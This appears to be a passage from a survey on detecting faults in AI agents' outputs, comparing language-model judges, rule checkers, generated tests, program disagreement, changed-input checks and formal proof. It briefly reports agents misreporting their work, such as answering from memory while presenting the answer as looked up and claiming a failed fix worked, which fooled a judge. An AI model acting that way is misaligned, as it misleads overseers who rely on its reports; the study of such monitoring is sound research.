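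The harm from reasoning text may depend on the prompt. When the judges saw the reasoning but had to give a general verdict instead of examining each step, Δ for faults that changed the answer was 0.69, about the same as without the reasoning. Ghafouri did not test the general prompt without the reasoning, so the effects of the prompt and the reasoning are hard to separate. Still, showing a judge more of the trace may not always improve its verdicts.

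Medical training did not help in the one direct comparison. MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 27B trained on medical material, had a Δ of 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the general model. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, which every other judge caught. Combining all six judges raised Δ only to 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. Ghafouri estimates that 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right if 5% of runs were faulty, and 25% if 1% were faulty.

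### Research with no fixed procedure

Judges do much worse on open-ended research, which has no single correct path, than on support-desk or hospital tasks, where they can check each step against a written procedure. For *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took traces and reports from research agents, which search for sources and write long answers with citations. They had a language model introduce one fault into each, such as a dropped search condition, an invented finding or a citation of the wrong source. Two annotators then checked the resulting 472 pairs of original and edited versions. Fourteen judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored the two versions separately, and a judge succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

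| Judge | Faults in reasoning | Faults in tool use | Faults in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The highest success rates in the three columns are also the highest of all 14 judges. These rates should not be compared with a coin toss, because ties counted as failures. A judge that always gave both versions the same score would succeed in 0% of pairs, and several small models came close to that on the traces. A judge may also notice a small fault in a long trace without lowering its score on a five-point scale. The results therefore show that the scores are a poor way to find single faults, but the success rates cannot be compared with the detection rates for the support desk.

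Scoring one step at a time improved the results considerably. On faults in reasoning, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. However, this prompt gave the judge the edited step to score, along with the steps before it. A deployed judge would not know which step to examine, so it would have to score them all and could raise a false alarm on each. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% per step and the errors were independent, the judge would raise at least one on about 26% of clean 30-step traces.

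Some faults were easier to detect in the whole trace, such as shallow reflection, in which the agent summarizes its findings without noticing what is missing. Asking the judge to reason before scoring had mixed effects on traces, although it helped stronger judges apply a scoring guide to finished reports.

### Faults the judge noted but the system ignored

A judge's observations are useful only if the system records them in a form that a person or program will read. Zhang and colleagues found this failure in the ordering assistant whose automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch. A language model scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. In a set of 220 conversations, it added notes to 125, and by a keyword count, 114 of these described problems with confirming an order or with the cart's contents.

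The scoring form had no category for such problems, so the judge marked 113 of the 114 as brand-voice faults. The gate did not use the scores, and it passed all 220 conversations. Likewise, in an earlier set, the gate failed 121 conversations because the assistant had not responded, but none because of the judge's notes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the faults and that the system lost the information. The judge's notes support this only in part, because nobody checked each one against the human reviews. In a separate sample of 80 conversations, one annotator found defects in 15 (19%) and another in 9 (11%), while the judge had written notes on 57% of the 220. If the two sets are comparable, many of the notes were false alarms, and connecting the notes to the gate would have blocked many good conversations.

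The automated checks did worst on faults that spanned several turns. In one conversation, a customer asked for the price of a flat white, then how much caffeine it had and whether it was stronger than a latte, and then told the assistant to confirm the order. To assess the last reply, a judge has to check whether the cart still matched what the assistant had proposed three turns earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge the state of the cart before and after each turn, but have not tested this. The test program that generated the conversations deliberately included many multi-turn faults, so such faults are probably less common with real customers.

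### Fixed rules for a written procedure

When a procedure is explicit, a program can check much of it without a language model. Mohammadi's eight rules require, for example, that every order number in a tool call comes from the request or an earlier tool response, that an eligibility check comes before any refund, and that the refund matches the authorised amount. The rules caught every fault of four types. They missed every fault of the other two types because no rule prohibited looking up an order twice or checked the text of the reply.

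Stricter rules can catch more faults but may also reject acceptable ways of working. Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule that required the exact order of steps in the script. It caught all 50 repeated lookups and raised no false alarms on the clean runs, which all followed the script. But when Qwen2.5-14B did the work, the ninth rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other checks had passed. In 25 of these, the agent had handed the case to a person more than once, and in 17 it had done so without checking eligibility. The missing checks were errors only if the shop requires an eligibility check before a case goes to a person, and someone would have to decide that before writing the rule.

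Ghafouri's rule checker for medical orders had access to the full patient record, so it could test, for example, whether a dose was right for the recorded laboratory result and whether the agent had retrieved that result first. The table compares the faults the checker caught with those caught by a majority of the six judges, which had the full trace.

| Fault | Runs | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
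|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong medical code | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 71% | 87% |

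Together, the checker and the judges caught 97% of the faults, counting a fault as caught if either flagged the run. They caught every fault of seven types, and the only faults both missed were misreported values. The two methods complement each other because they fail for different reasons. The checker had no rule against ordering the wrong test with a valid code, but the judges could see that the order did not match the request. The judges sometimes overlooked a missing step, which a program can easily detect.

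Even a grader with access to correct answers can miss faults in the procedure. The benchmark's grader, which compares answers and orders with reference solutions, accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check, though it caught every fault of the other seven types.

The test with injected faults could not measure the checker's false alarms, because Ghafouri had used the checker to select the correct runs. In 1,260 ordinary runs by two agents, the checker flagged 9 of the 587 that the grader accepted, a false alarm rate of 1.5% by the grader's verdicts. In those 9 runs, the agent had rightly placed no order but had never looked up the result that justified this. The checker flagged a quarter of all the runs, which implies that it caught about 45% of those the grader rejected and missed more than half of the agents' own failures.

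### Writing rules about the order of events

Elkoussy and Perez write such rules in a form of *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation becomes

G(search → F cite),

where G means "at every point in the trace" and F means "at that point or later". A program can reject a forbidden tool call before it runs, but it cannot know that a citation is missing until the run has ended.

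Each rule has a weight, and an agent's *compliance score* is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. If three rules have weights of 4, 3 and 3 and the agent breaks one with a weight of 3, its score is 0.7. Scoring the same trace always gives the same result and shows which rules the agent broke.

A model can get a low compliance score and still answer correctly. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of task that required calling simple arithmetic tools in a prescribed pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the tasks correctly but averaged 0.74 on compliance, mostly because it made calls in the wrong order. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 on compliance but answered only 43% correctly. Across all combinations of model and task, the correlation between compliance and accuracy was 0.60. The researchers generated the rules from reference solutions, whereas a deployed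 system would need an expert to write them.

### The grounding rule

One of their rules needs no knowledge of the right procedure. The *grounding rule* requires every name in the answer to appear in something the agent read:

for every *e* in *N*(*a*), *e* is in *R*(*τ*),

where *N*(*a*) is the set of file paths, functions and other identifiers in the answer *a*, and *R*(*τ*) is the set that the program finds in files opened during the trace *τ*. The rule should catch an agent that answers from memory and presents the result as something it looked up.

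Elkoussy and Perez tested the rule on their questions about where Python libraries define functions and classes. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B had to find a function in the plotting library matplotlib. It listed three folders, opened no files and named the library's main file. The answer was wrong, and the rule flagged it because the model had not read that file.

Their published results make it possible to test the rule as an error detector, although they do not present it that way. They divide each model's answers into correct and incorrect, and into those that satisfied the rule and those that did not. Counting every answer that broke the rule as flagged gives these rates for the ordinary prompt:

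| Model | Answers correct | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 46% | 69% | −0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.8% | 97% | 100% | −0.03 |
| All three | 36.5% | 74% | 97% | −0.23 |

Across the three models, the rule flagged about 74% of the wrong answers but 97% of the correct ones. It flagged nearly every answer from the two larger models. The combined gap is partly due to the weakest model, which gave nearly half of the wrong answers and was flagged far less often than the others. But the rule did not identify errors within any single model either.

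The rule failed because some correct answers lacked support in the trace and some wrong answers had it. An agent could often find the right file path from a folder listing or from memory, without opening the file. The rule flagged such answers because seeing a path in a folder listing did not count as reading the file. In other runs, an agent opened a file that did not contain the function and named it anyway, so its wrong answer satisfied the rule.

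A stricter prompt did not fix this. It told the models to name only things they had read and, if they could not find the answer, to say they did not know. More answers then passed the rule, but many were refusals, which pass automatically because they contain no names to check. Refusals made up 92% of the passing answers from Qwen3.5-397B, 71% of those from Gemma and 16% of those from Qwen3.5-9B. Under this prompt, the rule flagged 65% of the wrong answers and 93% of the correct ones.

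For these repository questions, a flag meant only that the agent had not opened the files it named. The rule may still be useful where an unsupported answer counts as a failure, as in a legal or medical report that must be based on the documents the agent consulted. It could also detect errors better on questions that a model can rarely answer without reading.

### Judges on the same answers

Elkoussy and Perez compared the rule with two judges, both using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The informed judge decided whether the trace supported every claim in the answer. It agreed with the rule on 77.6% of the answers, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09, because most of the agreement came from answers that both flagged. The informed judge was even stricter than the rule. It passed 6.4% of the answers, while the rule passed 20.9%. About 37% of all the answers were correct, so the judge must have flagged at least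 83% of the correct ones. It was asked to assess support, so this is not a fair test of how well a judge with a trace can detect errors.

The blind judge had to decide whether each answer was correct. Its results are harder to interpret because the paper does not state whether the judge's "precision" is the share of its "wrong" verdicts that were right or the share of its "correct" verdicts that were right. The figures for Qwen3.5-9B fit only the second definition, although the paper's notation and discussion suggest the first. If only 11.5% of the judge's "wrong" verdicts on that model's answers had been right, its verdicts could have matched the truth for at most 11% of the answers, but the paper reports 63.9%.

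On that reading, the reported precision and agreement are enough to calculate both error rates for the ordinary prompt:

| Model that wrote the answers | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 66% | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93% | 77% | 0.16 |
| All three | 82% | 70% | 0.11 |

The blind judge therefore separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than the grounding rule, but it still rejected most of the correct ones. It probably could not recall where each library defines a function, and it could not find out from the answer alone. A program with access to the repository could open the named file and search it for the definition.

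## Checking by execution: tests, disagreeing programs and changed inputs

When an output is code, a detector can run it as well as read it. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to change Django, a Python framework for building websites, so that a certain database query accepted only the values true and false. The agent's patch, which came with a test, changed the right code and read well. It checked that the value was equal to `True` or `False`, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the query still accepted 1. A reviewer could easily overlook this error, but running a single query with the value 1 exposes it.

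Running a program shows what it does, but not whether that is correct. Checking correctness requires a reference to compare against, such as a specification, a test with an expected result, or a second program written for the same task. In ordinary use, this reference often comes from a language model too, so it can also contain mistakes.

### Tests written by a model

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), a model trained to write tests explores the project, reads its existing tests and writes a script of ten new ones that cover different inputs and unusual cases. The script runs on every candidate patch, and a patch's score is the number of new tests it passes. The project's existing tests, called regression tests, also run on each patch to check whether it broke something that used to work. Only the patches that pass the most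 regression tests keep their scores.

A useful new test should fail before the repair and pass after it. Guo and colleagues therefore ran each generated test on the unrepaired code and kept it only if it failed because the expected behaviour was missing, not because of a setup error. This removes tests that pass whatever the patch does, but not tests with a wrong expected value, which fail on both the unrepaired code and a correct repair.

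Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, classify a test by what happens when it runs on a faulty version of the code and on a correct one:

| | Passes on the correct version | Fails on the correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on the faulty version | Reveals the fault | Invalid |
| Passes on the faulty version | Weak | Enforces the fault |

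Researchers inserted small faults into 145 past changes to three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the libraries' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the library, 2.4% to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault, while 8% to 17% enforced it. Most of the others gave no useful signal. A test that enforces a fault can do more harm than no test, because it makes the fault look intended and fails when someone corrects it. Between 83% and 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still did so after several later changes to the library.

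This is partly because such tools revise a test until it passes on the code they were given, and usually discard it if it never does. A test that reveals the fault fails on that code, so the tool rewrites or discards it. Charoosaei and colleagues saw revealing tests only because they kept those that still failed after the maximum number of revisions.

Writing tests from a description of the problem avoids this trap, but the tests are often wrong for other reasons. *REAgent* (2026) counted generated tests as correct if they reproduced the original bug, they passed after the official repair, and the regression tests always passed. Asking a model directly for tests gave 12.97% correct on average. The paper's method, which refines the tests over several rounds, reached averages of 23% to 46%.

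The tests that agents write while working are often not real checks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) examined 5,000 runs by six models. In every model whose tests it analysed, statements that print a value outnumbered statements that compare a value with an expected one. The agent must judge for itself whether a printed value is right, which brings back the weaknesses of self-judgement. Prompting the agents to write more or fewer test files did not significantly change how many issues they solved.

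A program can pass a check because the tests never ran. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found that the published checking code for one set of short Python programs defined its tests but never called them. As a result, all 533 programs labelled correct passed, and so did 252 labelled faulty. When Farrag called the tests, 507 of the 533 passed and none of the 252 did.

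### Rejecting wrong patches and accepting correct ones

A test that accepts one correct patch may reject another. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 software issues and ran the tests on 82,579 patches from many agents. Each issue had an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches, according to its official tests. The generated tests accepted a patch if it passed all of them and rejected it if it consistently failed at least one.

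| Agent that wrote the tests | Fail before the official repair and pass after it | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Issues with no mistakes at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 49.6% | 84.7% | 61.7% | 5.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

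GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught the most wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. Opus 5's tests caught slightly fewer wrong patches and accepted many more correct ones, so their discrimination was at least 0.53, compared with at least 0.39 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are minimums because some of the correct patches that the tests did not accept gave no clear result instead of failing. The last column is a very strict measure, since one mistake on any of about 134 patches counts as failure, and the differences between the top three agents are not statistically significant. Lu and colleagues also left out issues that agents could consistently reproduce, so these rates describe harder issues than usual.

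One of the issues concerned Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its default setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests correctly failed on the broken version and passed on the official repair. Unlike the official tests, however, they did not check the order of the addresses, so they accepted a patch labelled wrong. They also required an error message when the setting was empty, so they rejected a patch labelled correct. The bug report specified neither behaviour. On this issue the tests rejected 66.2% of the wrong patches and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones. Some of the mistakes in the table may therefore be reasonable readings of an incomplete request, which better test-writing alone would not prevent.

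### Tests compared with judges

On short programs, good tests have picked the best solution more often than judges have. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) took five solutions of varying quality to each problem in two collections of small Python tasks. When OpenAI's o3-mini wrote ten tests per problem, the solution that passed the most tests was the best one 88.2% of the time in one collection and 79.9% in the other. The best *reward models*, which are models trained to score answers, picked the best solution 77.4% and 75.1% of the time. The results depended heavily on which model wrote the tests, and those written by Llama-3.1-8B picked the best solution only 55.9% and 48.5% of the time.

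Tests have less of an advantage on repairs to large projects, where a model has to get the project running and find the relevant behaviour before it can test anything. Experimenters usually compare methods by having an agent attempt each software issue several times, letting each method choose one patch, and counting the issues that the chosen patches solve. *R2E-Gym* did this with 26 attempts at each of 500 real issues from SWE-bench Verified. Its judge was a model trained to predict success from the whole trace of an attempt. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, used 16 attempts by each of two models on the same issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests and GPT-5 was the judge. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested only a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chose among three attempts at each issue, one from each of three stronger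 agents.

| Experiment | Single attempt | Chosen by tests | Chosen by judge | Best other method | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R2E-Gym* | 34.4% | 43.7% | 42.8% | 51.0% (tests and judge) | 64.4% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 22.6% | 33.6% | 37.1% | 40.6% (checklist) | 51.4% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder | 39.6% | 49.0% | 50.2% | 54.2% (checklist) | 65.6% |
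| *LLM-as-a-Verifier* | 76.1% | – | 78.2% | – | 84.4% |

In *R2E-Gym*, tests alone and the judge alone each achieved about 30% of the possible gain over a single attempt, and together they achieved 55%. Each made up for a weakness in the other. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the leading correct patches from the leading wrong ones, so many patches tied. The judge gave every patch a different score, but it relied heavily on the agent's account of its work. In one case it approved a failed attempt, and the text it weighted most heavily included the agent's claim that the fix worked. Without the agent's trace, the judge chose a correct patch for only 37.6% of the issues.

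The combined method first keeps the patches the judge rates highest, then adds the judge's probability to the number of tests passed. The probability is at most 1, so it mainly breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests.

Raghavendra and colleagues use a checklist to give a judge knowledge of the project without running the patch. An agent reads the project and writes weighted criteria, such as which functions the repair must cover, and the judge marks each patch against them. For Qwen3-32B's patches, the scores separated correct from wrong with an AUROC of 0.886. This does not show that reading a patch is generally better than running it, because the tests in this comparison may have been weak. The same agent wrote both the tests and the checklist, and a test-writing attempt scored zero if it produced no usable file.

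A judge's errors can also change as the agents it checks improve. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, used the projects' tests to measure how often three judges accepted failed patches from eight versions of one coding agent, all working on the same 250 issues. The judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable versions. The rank correlation between capability and false acceptance averaged 0.94, and the judges' ability to tell correct patches from failed ones fell almost as consistently. This is probably because a stronger agent's failures look more like correct work. A test's result doesn't depend on how correct a patch looks, but the remaining faults may be subtler and harder to write a test for.

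### Showing a judge the test results

A team can combine the methods by running tests and giving the results to a judge. How much this helps depends on which tests are available. Guo and colleagues compared six models as reviewers of GPT-5.4's repairs. When the evidence was organized but not checked, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty patches in a small development set but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. With the results of the official tests, two of the six reviewers classified all 122 held-out patches correctly. But those tests also defined which patches were correct, so this result shows only that the reviewers could use decisive evidence when they had it.

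The official tests are not available in practice, so Guo and colleagues replaced them with generated tests and automatic checks for errors the patch had introduced, and sent unresolved cases to a reviewer. This system caught 76% of GPT-5.4's faulty patches but also rejected 66% of its acceptable ones, a difference of only 10 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's patches, the figures were 80% and 67%. Most of the false alarms came from cases the automatic checks had left unresolved.

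Farrag tested a more modest kind of evidence, the results of running the examples already in a task description. Six models from 2026 reviewed 1,036 short programs with and without these results. Seeing the results lowered the false-alarm rate by 1.5 percentage points, from about 16%, and the false-acceptance rate by 0.5 points, from 0.8%. The models already accepted few faulty programs without the results, so there was little room to catch more faults. The examples also probably cover ordinary inputs, on which a program with a subtle fault behaves correctly.

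Many of the apparent false alarms were correct rejections of faulty programs that the tests had passed. Farrag examined the programs that had passed their tests but that at least one reviewer had rejected, and looked for inputs on which they failed. This search found 39 more faulty programs, and a reviewer had already named the fault in 29 of them. Correcting the labels lowered the false-alarm rate without execution results from 16.0% to 5.9% and reduced the benefit of showing those results to 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. The search was bound to favour the reviewers because it concentrated on rejected programs, but it shows that a careful reader can find faults that a limited set of tests misses.

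### Programs that disagree

Two programs for the same task can be checked against each other even without an expected result. Farrag tested a filter, designed by Jin and Chen, that compares a program with a judge's proposed correction. The filter runs both on the same inputs and drops the judge's complaint if their outputs are identical or if the correction fails where the original does not. It removed 62 of 195 complaints about Python programs labelled correct, but also 11 justified complaints about faulty ones.

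Among the complaints it kept, there were 64 cases where the two programs differed on an input that the task allowed. The task description supported the correction's output in 57 of them and the original's in 2. The disagreements had found real faults in programs that the benchmark treated as correct.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this idea into a measure. A model writes several programs for one task, and a generator produces inputs for them. Let *A* and *B* be two programs sampled independently, *X* a random input and *f* the correct program. Then

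error: *E* = P(*A*(*X*) ≠ *f*(*X*))

incoherence: *I* = P(*A*(*X*) ≠ *B*(*X*)).

Measuring the error requires the correct program, but measuring the incoherence does not. If *A* and *B* give different outputs for the same input, they can't both match *f*, so at least one is wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so

*I* ≤ *E* + *E* = 2*E*, and therefore *E* ≥ *I*/2.

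If two programs disagree on 24% of inputs on average, the model's programs must give wrong outputs on at least 12%.

To test the method, Valentin and colleagues had each of 16 models write ten programs for every task in MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python problems, and ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task. Among the tasks where the programs made any error, incoherence detected 69% on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. Ranking the models by incoherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by correctness, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

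Generating more programs per task catches more errors but is expensive. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task detected 40% of the tasks with errors for about $2, ten detected 72% for about $9, and fifty detected 81% for about $44. Making the model choose its words more randomly also helped, raising detection from 54% at the lowest setting to 81% at the highest. Extra inputs cost almost nothing, but going from 100 to 10,000 raised detection only from 68% to 74%.

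Valentin and colleagues report that the method never produces false positives, which is true of tasks but not of individual programs. If nine programs are right and one is wrong, their disagreement correctly shows that the model can fail on the task, but a team that withheld all ten would withhold nine correct programs. The guarantee also assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. Two acceptable programs can give different outputs if the task leaves something unspecified, as the Caddy report did.

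### Mistakes that every program shares

Suppose the task is to find the median of a list. For a list of even length, the median is the average of the two middle values, but some programs return only one of them. If half of the test lists have an even length and their middle values always differ, the error and incoherence depend on how many programs make this mistake:

| Programs with the mistake | Error | Incoherence | Error guaranteed by the bound |
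|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Incoherence is the same when 10% of the programs are wrong as when 90% are, and it is zero when all of them are. The bound still holds in the last row, where every program is wrong, but it guarantees nothing. Running more inputs cannot help there, because the programs agree on every input. Stable mistakes cause the same weakness when a model repeats an answer in words.

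In the experiments, on the MBPP tasks where all ten programs agreed, they still gave wrong outputs on 19% of inputs on average, compared with 30% across all tasks. On HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%. Agreement is therefore some evidence of correctness, but on MBPP the error rate when the programs agreed was still almost two-thirds of the overall rate. Mixing programs from different models might expose more shared mistakes, but Kohli found strong correlations among judges, which suggests that different models may also misread a task in the same way.

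### Checking the equations in a solution

Execution can also check written reasoning if it contains calculations. Hegde (2026) tested this in *Detection Is Not Enough* on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which answered 27.8% of the GSM8K school mathematics questions correctly. This model is much weaker than those of 2026. In Zhou's experiment, the smaller Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the same questions when it could reason.

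Hegde used a program to extract every equation from a solution and an algebra system to mark each one true or false. Other signals included whether the solution used all the numbers in the question and whether each step used only known values. A classifier trained on labelled solutions combined the signals into a score, which reached an AUROC of 0.741. At the chosen threshold, it flagged about half of the wrong solutions and 18% of the correct ones.

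The main obstacle was that in 67.1% of the wrong solutions, the model chose the wrong calculation but carried it out correctly, so the solution contained no false equation. The classifier flagged only 12% of the solutions that followed a wrong plan, a smaller share than it flagged among correct solutions.

One question concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Janet eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. The correct income is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars. The model wrote:

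16 × 3 = 48

48 − 3 = 45

45 − 4 = 41

2 × 41 = 82

Only the solution's first step makes no sense, because it multiplies the number of eggs by the number eaten. Checking the arithmetic cannot reveal this mistake, since every equation is true. The solution also uses every number from the question and ends with an amount of money.

### Changing a number and asking again

To detect such mistakes, Hegde treated the solution as a program whose inputs are the numbers in the question. With *e* for eggs laid, *b* for eggs eaten at breakfast, *m* for eggs in muffins and *p* for the price, the duck solution becomes

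income = *p* × (*e* × *b* − *b* − *m*).

The method then changes one number in the question, runs the program to predict the new answer, and has the model answer the changed question from scratch. The original solution is supported if the two answers match and refuted if they don't. This check doesn't require the correct answer or a judge.

| Question | Prediction from the solution | Model's new answer | Correct answer |
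|---|---|---|---|
| Price changes from 2 to 5 dollars | 5 × 41 = 205 | 450 | 45 |
| Eggs laid change from 16 to 32 | 2 × (96 − 3 − 4) = 178 | 72 | 50 |

Both changes refute the faulty solution, but they would have refuted a correct one too, because the right formula, *p* × (*e* − *b* − *m*), gives 45 and 50, and the model answered 450 and 72. The test compares a solution with the model's answer to a new question, so it can't distinguish a mistake on the new question from a mistake in the solution.

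Across 847 solutions that the method could test, it refuted 83.6% of the wrong ones and 45.5% of the correct ones, a discrimination of 0.38. It refuted 81.4% of the solutions that followed a wrong plan or misread the question, which are mistakes that equation checking missed. The false-alarm rate was high mainly because the model answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly. When Hegde compared the predictions with the true answers to the changed questions, those from correct solutions matched 77.9% of the time and those from wrong solutions 7.2%.

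Support was therefore better evidence than refutation. Of the supported solutions, 60.6% were correct, compared with 31.6% of all solutions tested. The method can miss a wrong solution when the model applies the same wrong procedure to the changed question, because the prediction and the new answer then agree. This happened with some of the 95 wrong solutions that received support. The method also requires a number that can be changed safely, which 29% of the test questions lacked.

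A stronger model would answer the changed questions more reliably, so the method should refute fewer correct solutions. However, the model's remaining mistakes might be more consistent, and the method cannot detect a consistent misreading. Hegde measured neither effect, so the rates for LLaMA-2-7B are a poor guide to current systems. The argument about equations applies better to them, since any model can follow a wrong plan without making an arithmetic mistake.

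### Machine-checked proof

A formal proof is the strongest check because it covers every case, not just a sample of inputs. The author writes the claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the claim holds as stated, no matter who wrote the proof or how it reads.

A proof can also rule out omissions, such as a missed root, which substitution cannot reveal. For example, proving that *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0 if and only if *x* is 2 or 3 shows that there are no other roots.

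The formal statement may still not match what the user intended. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list, and a model formalizes this as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies that statement. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

Yin points out that in traditional program verification a person writes the specification and the verifier takes it as given, whereas a language model may now write both the work and the statement to prove about it. Safe, a system in Yin's survey, uses Lean to check individual reasoning steps, but a model writes the statements that Lean checks. In Yin's case studies, a checker that gave the right verdict in all 42 of its unit tests still failed in use, because it received the wrong subproblems from the model and never received the final answer.

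A person or a second model therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original request, which requires understanding both the formal language and the request. This can be much less work than reading the proof, since a short statement may have a very long proof. Formal proof is also unavailable for many outputs. As Yin argues, it applies only to properties that someone can define formally, so it can establish that a dose follows from a written rule, but not that the patient has the disease.

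## Acting on flags and estimating error rates

When a detector flags an output, the system can regenerate it, revise it, withhold it or pass it to a person. A team can also add up the detector's verdicts to estimate how many of a model's outputs are wrong. Both uses must allow for the detector's own mistakes.

### When a retry is worth making

The simplest response to a flag is to have the model answer again and keep the new answer. This can repair a wrong answer, but it can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Hegde worked out when the exchange pays. Suppose a detector flags *N* answers with precision *π*, so *πN* of them are wrong and (1 − *π*)*N* are correct. Let *R* be the share of the flagged wrong answers that a retry repairs, and *D* the share of the flagged correct answers that it damages. The number of correct answers then changes by

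Δ = *N*(*πR* − (1 − *π*)*D*).

This is positive only if *πR* is greater than (1 − *π*)*D*, which rearranges to

*π* > *D*/(*R* + *D*).

The threshold depends only on how often retries repair wrong answers and how often they damage correct ones. The example detector from the start flags 40 wrong answers and 95 correct ones. If retries repaired half of the wrong answers and damaged a tenth of the correct ones, the model would gain 20 correct answers and lose about 10. If they damaged a quarter of the correct ones, it would lose about 24 and have fewer correct answers than before.

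Hegde measured both rates for LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics, using the detector that checks a solution's equations. It flagged 540 of 1,319 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 correct. Retries repaired 58 of the wrong answers (*R* = 12.3%) and damaged 50 of the correct ones (*D* = 74.6%). The break-even precision was therefore 85.9%, and the detector's precision was 87.6%. The net gain of 8 answers, which could be due to chance, raised accuracy from 27.8% to 28.4%.

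With a perfect detector, all 540 retries would have gone to wrong answers. Repairing 12.3% of them would have gained only about 66 correct answers, or 5 percentage points. Doubling the repair rate with the existing detector would have gained about as much. Both estimates assume that the other rates stay the same, but a better detector might flag errors that are easier or harder to repair.

Retries repaired few wrong solutions because most had no correct part to build on. In about 84% of failures, the solution either contained no false equation or went wrong at its first step, so a retry meant starting over on a question the model had just failed. Stronger models that make isolated slips may have a much higher repair rate, but the break-even rule holds for any model.

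The rule also applies to other actions, such as sending the question to a larger model. If a person reviews each flagged answer and never changes a correct answer to a wrong one, *D* is zero and every repair improves accuracy. Low precision then wastes the reviewer's time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Revising on a judge's feedback

A judge can also describe the defects it finds, so that the model can revise its answer instead of starting again. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Two small open models wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 requirements. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported defects, the original model revised its response, and the program checked the revision. The researchers repeated the test on factual questions and school mathematics.

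| Feedback before one revision | IFEval requirements met | HaluEval questions correct | GSM8K problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, no revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Instruction to revise, no report | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Report based on the correct result | 90% | 81% | 91% |

For IFEval, the last row is a perfect list of the unmet requirements. On the other two tests, the report stated only that an answer was wrong.

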